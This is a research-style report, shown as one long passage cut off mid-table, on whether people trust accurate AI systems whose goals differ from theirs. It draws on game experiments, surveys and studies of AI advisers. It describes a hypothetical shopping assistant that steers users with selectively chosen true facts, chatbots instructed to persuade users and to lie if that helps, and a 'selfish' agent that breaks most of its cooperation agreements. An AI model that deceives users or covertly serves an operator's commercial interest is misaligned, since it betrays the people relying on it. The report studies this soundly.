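# Will people trust and cooperate with a reliable AI whose goals differ from theirs?

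## Reliability, goals, trust and cooperation

Researchers in psychology, economics, philosophy and computer science study human trust in artificial intelligence. Much of their work is about whether people rely on an AI system about as much as its accuracy warrants. A narrower question is whether people keep trusting and cooperating with a system that is accurate, predictable and skilled but pursues goals they do not share. This question matters because AI systems now advise people, sell to them and act on their behalf, while the companies that run the systems have their own interests.

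Suppose a shopper asks a retailer's AI assistant to help her choose between two coffee machines that cost the same. If she knew both well, she would value machine A at $100 and machine B at $70. The maker of B pays the retailer for every sale, and the retailer has set up its assistant to sell B. Everything the assistant tells her is true, but it dwells on B's large water tank and doesn't mention that B is noisy, which she would have cared about more. She buys B and ends up $30 worse off than if she had bought A. An assistant could also steer her just by choosing which questions to ask, which *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explores in simulation. According to Digiday's *As AI shopping assistants multiply*, Walmart's assistant Sparky and Amazon's Alexa for Shopping already carry advertisements, and Instacart has begun testing sponsored products in its own assistant.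 This does not show that any of them steers shoppers the way the imagined assistant does.

Reliability is how regularly a system is accurate, competent and predictable at its task, whatever goal it serves. The imagined assistant is highly reliable, but it has misaligned goals, meaning goals that lead a system to choose outcomes its users would reject if they understood them. Such goals may come from a system's training, from an operator (here the retailer) or from the payoffs of a game designed by an experimenter. A system's "goal" here is whatever its choices tend to bring about, whether or not it wants anything in the way a person does.

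### Why accuracy does not imply cooperation

Experimenters often study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns $3; if both defect, each earns $1. If only one defects, the defector earns $5 and the cooperator earns nothing. If a player thinks her partner will cooperate with probability *p*, she expects to earn 3*p* by cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, by defecting. Defecting therefore earns her *p* + 1 more on average. That is at least $1 whatever she believes, and it grows as she becomes surer that her partner will cooperate. Yet if both players defect, each earns $2 less than if both had cooperated.

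A scrupulously truthful machine can defect in this game, because defecting doesn't require lying about its actions or plans. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which proposes standards under which AI systems would avoid stating falsehoods, makes this point and also gives the example of a truthful system whose objective is to maximise its owner's bank balance. The owner cares about other things too, but the system might steal from other people's accounts to raise the balance. Truthfulness constrains only what a system asserts, so even a system that refused to answer any question would satisfy it.

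Evans and colleagues nonetheless expect truthful systems to lean towards cooperation, because systematic deception is much harder for a system that cannot lie. This is a conjecture, and they also note that a system free to share only some consequences of its actions could mislead a listener through a biased selection, as the coffee-machine assistant does.

### Trust, reliance and cooperation

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to act well. This definition is adapted from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). On their account, the person must have something to lose and be willing to risk it whether or not she can monitor or control the other party. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's advice or handing it a task, with or without trust. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review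 of how people use automated equipment, Lee and See argue for separating the attitude from the behaviour, because workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect whether an operator switches a machine on. Cooperation means choosing an action that benefits both parties when a selfish choice would benefit the chooser more in the short run.

Any of these can occur without the others. Lee and See observe that an operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to engage it. Reliance without trust is also common. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that many programmers adopt AI tools even though they distrust their accuracy. In an experiment with chatbot advisers, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that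 participants rated one adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed it on 61% of the final questions.

Mayer and colleagues discuss cooperation without trust at greatest length. An employee may work willingly with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. She appears to trust the colleague, but she runs no risk. Trust without cooperation occurs in the prisoner's dilemma whenever a player is confident that her partner will cooperate and takes the $5. A driver who follows a navigation app relies on it without cooperating with it, since she gives up nothing for its benefit.

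These distinctions affect how to read the evidence, because many studies measure a behaviour and report it as trust. Baltes and colleagues criticise software studies that measure programmers' trust by the share of AI-written code they accept. Jones and colleagues describe people as "trusting" a chatbot when they change their answers to agree with it, which this report calls reliance.

Predictability, which is part of reliability, is also not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". His staff can predict his reaction perfectly, so nobody brings him bad news. Similarly, a shopper who discovered that the assistant recommends B every time would be better able to predict it but less willing to let it choose.

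Some philosophers object that nobody can trust a machine. They argue that relying on something takes only a forecast from its past performance, whereas trusting someone involves expectations about motives and commitments, which machines lack. In the trust chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues answer that people may experience their dealings with an assistant as a relationship of trust, and that they can also trust a machine in a derived sense, by trusting those who built and tested it. The second answer is enough for the present question, because the shopper should worry about the motives of the retailer, who can betray her.

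### What trust is based on

Mayer and colleagues trace trust to beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable, so consistently pursuing profit at all costs is not enough. The three can vary independently. For example, a junior employee may think a senior manager is brilliant and honest but still hide her mistakes from him, because he has no particular attachment to her and might use what she tells him for the company's benefit.

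Lee and See applied this scheme to machines. Performance is what the automation does and how well; process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation; purpose is why its designers developed it. The 2024 chapter reduces the list to two kinds of trust. Competence trust is trust that a system has the skill to do its task, and alignment trust is trust that the system, or its developer, has the right motives and commitments towards the user. The schemes correspond roughly as follows.

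| What the person expects | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* | The coffee-machine assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can do the job | Ability | Performance | Competence trust | Knows both machines and states the facts correctly |
| It works by acceptable principles or methods | Integrity | Process | Alignment trust (commitments) | States no falsehood, but picks its facts to suit the sale |
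| It is there for her good | Benevolence | Purpose | Alignment trust (motives) | Exists, in this case, to sell B |

The middle row fits least well because "process" involves both competence and alignment. Whether an algorithm suits the situation is partly a matter of skill. Under "purpose", Lee and See expect operators to trust a machine more readily once they know what its designers meant it to do. That is plausible for an autopilot, but a shopper who learned the intent behind the B-selling assistant would have reason to trust it less.

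There is some evidence that ordinary users make the same main distinction. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups survey questions whose answers rise and fall together. It found four dimensions: competence trust, benevolence and integrity combined, emotional trust, and perceived risk. Because benevolence and integrity grouped together, this result supports the two-part division better than the three-part one. But people can still base one kind of trust on another. Lee and See note that people infer how a machine works from watching it perform, and infer its designer's intent from how it works. An accurate assistant can therefore gain alignment trust that it does not deserve.

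### Two more experimental tasks

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player may defect out of greed or out of fear that her partner will defect. The trust game separates these motives by having the players move in turn. The first player starts with $10 and gives any part of it to the second. The experimenter triples that part, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player gives *x* dollars and the second returns a share *r* of the tripled sum, the first finishes with 10 − *x* + 3*rx*, so she gains only if *r* is more than one third. If she gives all $10, a partner who returns half leaves both of them with $15, and one who returns nothing keeps $30 and leaves her with nothing. Researchers infer her trust from how much she gives, but generosity or a taste for gambling can also raise that amount. A sensible player would give nothing to an AI partner that returned nothing in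 every round, even though its behaviour would be perfectly predictable.

In the advice task, a person answers a question, receives advice and answers again, and the change in her answer measures how much she relies on the advice. If each right answer pays $1, someone who is right 60% of the time earns an average of 60 cents a question on her own, and 90 cents if she always follows an adviser that is right 90% of the time. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants answered 30 two-option reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. Over the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested how much that record affected participants' reliance on the chatbot. Participants in this experiment got feedback afterwards on whether an answer was correct,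 but those in the second experiment did not.

The task can't separate an adviser's goal from its accuracy, because each question has one right answer and an adviser that aims for a wrong one must give wrong advice. The coffee-machine case avoids this problem because the best choice depends on what the shopper values, so an adviser can get every fact right and still work against her.

### What an experiment can vary

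An experimenter can change a system's accuracy, its goals or payoffs, or what people are told about it. Jones and colleagues changed accuracy, and "helpful" is their name for the chatbot that was always right. An older experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, described by Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, changed what people were told. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot and received true or false information about which it was, so the researchers could separate the effect of a partner's play from the effect of its label. Telling people that a system is an AI may not have the same effect as telling them whose interest it serves.

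Testing whether people will trust and cooperate with a reliable AI whose goals differ from theirs requires changing the AI's goals while keeping its accuracy fixed. Otherwise, people who abandon an adviser with different goals may only be reacting to bad advice. A clean test would compare two equally knowledgeable advisers with the same track record, one that gains when the person chooses well and one that gains when the person buys a particular product. It would also have to record what people knew about the advisers' goals, since they can't react to a difference they have no way of noticing.

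Few experiments change an AI's goal without also changing its reliability. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), a chatbot promoted either the better or the worse of two index funds, one of which was indisputably superior, so the quality of its advice changed along with its goal. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) came closer to separating the two. It had 2,012 readers choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were marked as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no worse than the rest. Some readers used a chatbot that listed the sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions, while others used one instructed to promote them. But the persuading chatbot wrote its own pitches, and an instruction to sell can change how accurately a model describes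 a book as well as which book it favours.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three advisers, built from each participant's own values, on eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, another matched only the decision, and a third matched only the reasons. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the reasons, because both advisers recommend the same decision. But differing reasons are a milder difference than opposed interests, because an adviser can reason differently from a person without gaining anything at her expense.

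There are so few clean tests that researchers can defend quite different answers. One view is that people judge a system by its results and will keep using one that performs well, whatever its purpose. Another is that people will stop using a system once they learn that its goals differ from theirs, however accurate it remains. Others argue that people are reluctant to trust or cooperate with machines whatever the machines' goals, and point to the machine penalty, the drop in cooperation when people know that their partner is a machine. A fourth view emphasizes incentives: cooperation can survive without shared goals where the parties meet repeatedly or where each has leverage, the ability to withhold something the other needs or to penalize it.

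## The view that good performance is enough

Those who think good performance is enough expect people to judge an AI system by its results and to ask about its goals only when the results disappoint them. People can already treat a navigation app this way for years. They keep using it because it gets them where they want to go, and they don't ask whose interests it serves.

Suppose a woman is 60% sure of her answer to a two-option question, and an adviser that has been right 90% of the time picks the other option. If the two make their mistakes independently, the odds that the adviser is right are 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6, or six to one, so she should switch. More generally, if she is right with probability *q* and the adviser with probability *a*, the odds in the adviser's favour are *a*(1 − *q*) to (1 − *a*)*q*, which are better than even whenever *a* is greater than *q*. She can estimate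 the adviser's accuracy from its record, so she doesn't need a theory of its motives to decide. Psychologists call a signal like the adviser's answer a cue, and call it valid to the extent that it predicts the truth. A cue can be valid even if its source has no motives, as a falling barometer is for rain.

On this view, a user who distrusts an AI adviser's motives can judge it by its record, which is much easier to check. Anything about the motives that matters to her should eventually show up there as bad advice, and she can then stop listening. As long as the advice is good, she loses nothing by listening to it.

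### What a record does to reliance

Jones and colleagues tested how well people learn from a chatbot's record. Across four experiments, they varied how often the chatbot was right but always instructed it to persuade the participant of an assigned answer, correct or not, and to lie if that helped. In the last of five conversations, it always argued against the participant's original answer. In some versions, a one-line hint or another human participant replaced the chatbot. The table shows the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer on the last question, grouped by the adviser's record on the first four.

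| Adviser | Last question | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (experiment 1) | One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Chatbot (experiment 2) | One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Chatbot (experiment 3) | One the participant had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
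| Chatbot (experiment 3) | One the participant had confidently got right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| One-line hint (experiment 3) | One the participant had confidently got right | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| One-line hint (experiment 3) | One the participant had confidently got right | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| Chatbot (experiment 4) | One the participant was confident about, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
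| Human (experiment 4) | One the participant was confident about, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In experiment 3, participants first answered the last question correctly, with 95% confidence on average, so anyone a chatbot persuaded switched to a wrong answer. Among participants who had received feedback, the chatbot with a perfect record persuaded 67% and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Participants who received no feedback never learned the chatbot's record. The always-wrong chatbot persuaded 48% of them and the always-right one 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

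If a good record persuades people by making advice a useful cue, it should also work when the adviser gives only an answer. The one-line hints tested this by naming an answer without arguing for it. Conversations persuaded 42% of people overall, and hints persuaded 17%. But among participants who got feedback, the odds of switching were about eight times as high with a perfect record as with a hopeless one in conversation, and about five times as high for hints. The difference between these effects was not statistically significant. The record had a somewhat larger effect in conversation on a secondary measure, the change in participants' confidence. Overall, the results fit the idea that people were learning how good a cue the adviser was, rather than forming a bond with it by talking.

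Participants also relied less on the chatbot without working out what it was for. Those in experiment 1 who had used the always-wrong chatbot knew that it was often wrong. On average, they rated the likelihood that it had simply made errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them, which was the truth, at 5.9. This fits the view, since disappointing results were enough to change their behaviour. It also leads Jones and colleagues to warn that people may treat a system that is working against them as if it were merely prone to mistakes.

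Human advisers benefited much less from a good record than chatbots did. In experiment 4, chatbots persuaded people in 83% of conversations and humans in 65%. On the last question, having been right every time rather than half the time raised the chatbot's success by 35 percentage points and the human advisers' by only six, which could be due to chance. The researchers described both only as "an advisor", though 94% of the people who talked to the chatbot guessed that it was an AI. The humans may have benefited less because they often defended right answers badly. Even when arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. If that is the reason, people were judging the quality of the arguments as well as the record. This is a problem for the simplest version of the view, but not for the broader claim that people judge performance.

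### Reliance before any results

People also rely on chatbots that have no record yet. In the first conversation of experiment 4, the chatbot persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. By the last conversation, the always-right chatbot persuaded 90%, but the increase was not significant. An exploratory comparison that better accounted for how often the chatbot was arguing for the truth did find a rise, from 74% to 90%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start out trusting chatbots and lose that trust when they see failures, rather than building it up from successes.

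Even failures had less effect than they should have. On a two-option question, an adviser that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because people can choose the opposite of what it recommends. Yet most participants in experiment 1 followed the always-wrong chatbot on the last question, even though they rated its reliability low.

Participants without feedback noticed some of the chatbot's errors but didn't trust it less as a result. During the first four conversations of experiment 3, the chatbot persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood, so people were evidently able to resist some of the false arguments. But in the fifth conversation, those who had heard only false arguments were no warier of the chatbot than those who had heard only true ones. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own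 answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was a bad adviser. They had no money at stake, and all five conversations took place in one session, so people with more at stake or months of experience might learn more.

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave people no track record to judge the AI by. Their four studies, with 1,305 participants, used versions of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Before choosing, they read that an AI system had already predicted their choice. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. Their choice could not change the contents, so taking both boxes would always earn them $1 more than taking only Box B.

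In the first study, 41% of participants gave up the guaranteed dollar, compared with 26% of those who read that a random wheel had determined what was in Box B. In the second, 42% to 45% gave it up with the AI and 15% with a random process. No AI was predicting anything, and the researchers didn't say how accurate its predictions were supposed to be. Ignorance of AI doesn't seem to explain the result, since people who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar.

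Leaving the dollar can make sense to someone who treats her own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If she thinks it predicts correctly with probability *p*, she expects 3*p* dollars from taking Box B alone and *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*, from taking both. She therefore expects more from Box B alone if *p* is above two thirds. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, just below that threshold. Those who took one box gave much the same estimates as those who took both, so believing the AI was accurate was not enough to make people give up the dollar. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in whether they reasoned as if their choice and the prediction were linked.

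In the fourth study, participants played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each. For one group, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. The share of this group taking only Box B fell over the rounds but was still 31% in the last, about twice the share among people facing a random process in the second study. Human experts can have the same kind of influence. When Naito and Shirado turned the puzzle into everyday scenarios, such as a job interview, participants gave up the sure benefit in 27% of cases if an AI had predicted their choice, 37% if a human expert had, and 11% if nobody had.

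The AI in these studies had no goal that conflicted with the participants' own, so we can't learn from the results how people treat a system whose goals conflict with theirs. The studies do show that people credit an AI with skill before it has demonstrated any. The view therefore needs to be amended, because people judge a system partly by the results they expect from AI in general, and some still expect those results after seeing the system fail.

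### Using AI without trusting it

Outside the laboratory, many people use AI without much trust in it. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that adoption and trust varied widely across the 37 countries Gallup surveyed with Microsoft. In Ireland, the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, half or fewer of daily users trust the information AI gives them, according to Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026). Across the whole survey, heavier users viewed AI more favourably. Good experiences may have improved their opinion of it, or people who already liked AI may use it more.

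AI use has grown in the United States, but trust has not. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of 5,154 adults surveyed in July 2026 had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. The share who had confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46% over the same period, so at least 26% of adults had used AI without that confidence. Gallup (2026) also found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

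These surveys asked about different kinds of trust. Trusting AI's information mostly means trusting its competence, while confidence that AI will act in the public interest, or that businesses will use it responsibly, is closer to alignment trust. Low alignment trust alongside growing use is what we would expect if good performance is enough, since people would keep using AI despite doubting the motives behind it.

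But use is a weak sign of satisfaction. Anyone who has tried a chatbot once counts as having used AI, and 31% of employed Americans in the Rutgers survey said their job requires it. Respondents were also wary of AI in decisions with serious consequences. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide without human oversight who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or faster medical treatment, and between 45% and 54% would keep it out of such decisions entirely. The gap between use and trust shows that people use AI despite distrusting it, but they may still care about its goals and use it only for tasks where bad motives could do them little harm. We can't tell from their answers whether they fear bad motives or just mistakes.

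### What a good record leaves out

Jones and colleagues varied a system's accuracy, and Naito and Shirado varied whether people believed an AI had predicted their choice. None of this evidence comes from varying a system's goals while keeping its accuracy fixed. Participants in both studies responded to results, or to the results they expected, without knowing anything about the system's goals, and they might have behaved differently if they had known them.

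The argument from track record also depends on a bad motive eventually producing results that look bad. This happens in the advice task, where each question has one right answer and the feedback reveals it, but it need not happen to the shopper who values coffee machine A at $100 and machine B at $70. Suppose each costs $60, and the retailer's assistant steers her to B. The coffee is good, everything the assistant told her was correct, and she is $10 better off than if she had bought nothing. She would have been $40 better off with A, but she never finds that out. Over many purchases, the assistant could build up an excellent record in her eyes while steering her to a worse choice each time. She can tell from experience whether a purchase was worth making, but not whether another would have been better or who gained from the one she made.

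A record is also good evidence only about questions like the ones that produced it. The retailer has a large stake in which coffee machine the assistant recommends but none in how it explains cleaning one, so the shopper would learn little about the recommendation from twenty good answers about cleaning. Similarly, in experiment 1, 24 participants had a chatbot that was right four times in a row and then argued for a false answer. It persuaded 96% of them, while a chatbot with a mixed record persuaded 71% of those it tried to mislead. The perfect record gave people a reason to accept the false answer, although the chatbot's instructions had not changed.

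Defenders of the view can reply that users rarely see anything except results. The shopper can't read the assistant's instructions or the retailer's contract with the maker of B. Even if she would mind the assistant's goal, it can't affect what she does if nothing she sees reveals it, so she will keep using the assistant as long as it seems to work. This prediction about uninformed users is hard to dispute, and the experiments support it. But this reply makes the view a claim about what people know rather than what they care about.

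Users often don't even see all the results. Jones and colleagues point out that people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they find it hard to spot errors. The outcome of financial or career advice may take years to arrive, a failed job application can have many causes, and some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer. Many people don't check even when they could. In a May 2026 poll of 1,501 American adults, more than a quarter had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it (Washington AI Network, *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*, 2026). Vigilance can fall further as a good record builds up. People may therefore keep relying on a system because they haven't seen it fail, even if they haven't seen it succeed.

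In other cases users know about more than the assistant's results. The shopper knows that the assistant belongs to the retailer, and she may learn from a label or a news report that the maker of B pays for each sale. If good performance is enough, she should keep following accurate advice after learning of such a conflict of interest.

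## The view that people withdraw when goals differ

Those who hold this view expect the shopper to stop following the assistant's advice once she learns that the maker of B pays for each sale. She can still believe that it knows both coffee machines well and describes them truthfully. She then keeps her competence trust but loses her alignment trust, and on this view she needs both. People already treat each other this way. A tenant may think her landlord's lawyer is the best in town and still not ask him whether to sign the lease.

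An adviser's skill is useful to her only if the adviser uses it on her behalf. Suppose an adviser can change the outcome of her decision by *s* dollars, and does so in her favour with probability *m* and against her otherwise. Following it gains her *sm* − *s*(1 − *m*), or *s*(2*m* − 1), on average. If *m* is 0.9, she gains $8 from an adviser that can change the outcome by $10, and $24 from one that can change it by $30. If *m* is 0.3, she loses $4 with the weaker adviser and $12 with the stronger one. So once she thinks an adviser is probably working against her, evidence of its skill should make her more reluctant to follow it.

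In *When Does Competence Matter*, which concerns trust between people, Zheng et al. (2023) also treat the value of competence as dependent on character, meaning whether a person intends to help or harm others. But their findings suggest that people may not need evidence of good character when the situation itself gives them some assurance.

### Shared values and past performance

The view comes from research on how the public perceives risk. Most people cannot check for themselves whether a pesticide or a nuclear plant is safe, so they have to decide whom to believe. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, proposed that people trust those who share the values that matter to them on the issue. People who trust those in charge of a technology should then see more benefit and less risk in it. This account closely fitted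 University of Zürich students' answers about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener.

Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003), in *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model*, added past performance. In their model, a person trusts an adviser more the closer their values are and, separately, has more confidence in an adviser who has performed well before. Both trust and confidence make her more willing to cooperate. Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model*, used the same model to explain how trust relates to perceived risk. The model's "trust" is close to alignment trust and its "confidence" to competence trust. Its "cooperation" includes taking advice, which is reliance.

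In the model, trust also influences confidence, because people may judge a poor performance less harshly if they trust the adviser's motives. Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher borrowed this idea from research on first impressions, in which information about morality tends to outweigh information about performance. When they surveyed people about electromagnetic fields, past performance was only weakly linked to confidence, while trust in motives raised confidence directly. They suggested that respondents knew too little about the subject to judge performance and relied on motives instead. If so, motives should matter most when people ask an AI about things they don't understand. But a later survey by Earle and Siegrist, which compared a familiar risk with an unfamiliar one, did not find quite the same pattern.

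Surveys can't establish that shared values cause trust, because someone who already likes nuclear power may conclude that the people who run it share her values. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of this literature, Siegrist (2021) concedes that most of the studies are surveys and reveal little about causes.

Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested the model by asking 152 students to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving, mining and travelling by bus. Each student saw estimates from two advisers, a government agency and a consumer organisation. One adviser's errors had a standard deviation of 5% of the true figure and the other's 20%. A photograph and a short text introduced each adviser, and the text gave the adviser's answers to five statements, such as "money matters more than most things", which the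 student had also answered. One adviser agreed with the student on all five and the other disagreed on all five. The adviser who agreed was the more accurate one for some students and the less accurate one for others. Students learned the true figure after each of the first 16 estimates but not after the last 16.

The researchers measured how close each of the last 16 estimates came to each adviser's figure. If the better adviser says 10 deaths per million, the worse one says 20 and the student answers 14, her answer is 4 away from the better adviser's figure and 6 away from the worse one's, so the better adviser gets 6/(6 + 4), or 0.6, of the weight. On average the better adviser got 0.61 when it was the government agency and 0.58 when it was the consumer organisation. Students gave it more weight if it shared their values. Their ratings of how much they trusted each adviser followed the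 same pattern, but favoured the better adviser less strongly than their estimates did.

This study is close to a clean test, which research on AI mostly lacks, because accuracy and values varied independently and students knew about both. It is also evidence against the idea that good performance is enough to earn trust. An adviser's opinion about money has no bearing on the death rate in scuba diving, so a student who cared only about accuracy should have ignored it and given the better adviser much more weight. When two sources make independent errors, the most accurate weighted average weights each in inverse proportion to the square of its typical error. Those squares were 400 and 25 here, so the better adviser should have received 94% of the weight, rather than roughly 60%.

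But the students adjusted how much weight they gave an accurate adviser with different values rather than abandoning it. Twyman and colleagues also did not find that accuracy mattered less when values differed, although the formula *s*(2*m* − 1) implies that it should. This is probably because the difference in values gave these advisers no motive to misstate a risk, so their skill was not a threat. Students also gave more weight to advisers of their own sex and age group, so some of the effect of shared values may come from a general preference for people like oneself, which might not extend to a machine.

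### Moral failures and performance failures

A stronger reason to think that motives can outweigh skill is that people weigh evidence about the two differently. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) draws on earlier psychological research showing that people give more weight to good evidence than bad when they judge competence, but more weight to bad evidence than good when they judge integrity. Its explanation is that success is more typical of competent people than failure is of incompetent people, while a bad act reveals more about a person's integrity than a good one.

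Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose an honest adviser misleads a client once in 100 conversations and a dishonest one does so once in five. A misleading answer is then 20 times as likely to come from the dishonest adviser. A truthful answer is only about 1.24 times as likely to come from the honest one (99% against 80%), so it takes about 14 truthful answers to cancel out one misleading answer. For skill, success is stronger evidence than failure. If an expert solves a hard problem half the time and a novice once in 50 attempts, a success is 25 times as likely to come from the expert, while a failure is only about twice as likely to come from the novice. On these numbers, a client would be right to forgive an expert's mistake and to drop an adviser she had caught misleading her, even after a dozen truthful answers.

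To find out whether people treat robots this way, an experimenter has to make both kinds of failure equally harmful. Otherwise people may lose more trust after a moral failure simply because it hurt them more. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (2022) sets out a comparison in which the person and the team lose the same number of points whether the robot's failure is one of morals or performance. The paper hypothesized that the two failures would affect trust differently, but did not specify which would reduce it more. Research on people also suggests that trust has to be repaired differently after a breach of integrity than after a lapse in competence, and Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati recommended in 2019 that robots too should respond differently to each.

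All this depends on people recognising a moral failure. The experiment by Jones and colleagues suggested that they may see deception as error, in which case they will forgive it as they would an expert's mistake.

### Matching a person's decisions or reasons

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman asked in 2021 whether people trust an artificial agent more when its values are similar to their own. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites their work among the evidence that people assess AI advisers by shared values as well as competence. It extends the question by separating an adviser's conclusions from its reasons.

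The 121 participants, from the United States and the United Kingdom, first completed a questionnaire about their values. In one of the eight dilemmas, they chose between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the adviser that matched both her decision and her reasons recommended the party because being there would show that she cared. The adviser that matched only her decision also recommended the party, but to strengthen her reputation. The adviser that matched only her reasons told her to stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not wearing oneself out.

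When participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar dilemma, they picked the one that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that matched both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. This is not good evidence that people avoid advisers who reason from other values, although the 40% share makes it look as if people care more about an adviser's values than its conclusions. If people did avoid such advisers, the one that matched only the decision should have done clearly worse than the one that matched both, because those two differed only in their reasons. Their shares were so close that the difference could easily be due to chance.

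Participants seem instead to have liked arguments that opposed the decision their values favoured but were made in terms they accepted. The researchers suggest that people may ask for advice to hear an alternative. It is easy to welcome a challenge from an adviser when one doesn't have to follow the advice.

This preference faded when participants considered giving the advisers work to do, such as replying to someone after a conflict or screening job candidates. Participants could now also refuse all three advisers, and did so in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. The drafting tasks involved different situations, but the consulting and acting choices covered the same six tasks, so the rise from 12% to 38% reflects what the adviser would be allowed to do.

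Everyone who refused could have chosen an adviser that had matched both their decisions and their reasons eight times in a row, so the refusals are not clearly the withdrawal this view predicts. Those who did let an adviser act for them divided their choices almost equally among the three. Giving the adviser more power made people more likely to refuse, but it didn't make them more particular about whose values the adviser shared. Those who refused may have doubted that the adviser would behave the same way in a new task, since they couldn't see in advance what it would do, or they may not have wanted a machine to apologise on their behalf.

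One exploratory result favours the view. Participants who ranked their values most sharply refused help more often than those who ranked them least sharply (17% vs 5% for consulting, 41% vs 16% for drafting). There was no clear link between how sharply participants ranked their values and whether they refused to let an adviser act.

The refusal rates may overstate how many people would go without help, because all of these choices were hypothetical. Participants who turned down an assistant didn't have to screen the job candidates themselves.

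### Fair, cooperative and selfish agents

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people had money at stake. The 1,152 participants, all students in China, played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a different partner each time. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10. Before choosing, the players exchanged two messages each and could agree to cooperate, but the agreement was not binding.

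Some participants played with other people and the rest with agents running on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The agents differed only in the personality that the researchers described to them. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, reports that the researchers told the cooperative agent to seek a high payoff for both players and the selfish agent to seek one only for itself. They told the fair agent to maximise its own payoff but also to care about fairness and its partner's feelings, though somewhat less than its own benefit. Participants had to infer these goals from the agents' messages and choices.

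The table covers the half of the participants who knew whether their partners were people or machines. The fifth column is the rate of agreement multiplied by the share of agreements that participants kept. Participants cooperated at least this often, because some also cooperated without an agreement. They rated trustworthiness from −3 to 3.

| Partner | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements the partner broke | Agreements the participant broke | Rounds in which the participant agreed and cooperated | Participant's overall cooperation, compared with human partners | Partner's trustworthiness |
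|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76% | 45% | 45% | 41% | – | −0.6 |
| Fair agent | 88% | 10% | 57% | 38% | 4 points lower (not significant) | 1.5 |
| Cooperative agent | 81% | 0% | 68% | 26% | 17 points lower | 2.4 |
| Selfish agent | 80% | 72% | 79% | 17% | 27 points lower | −1.4 |

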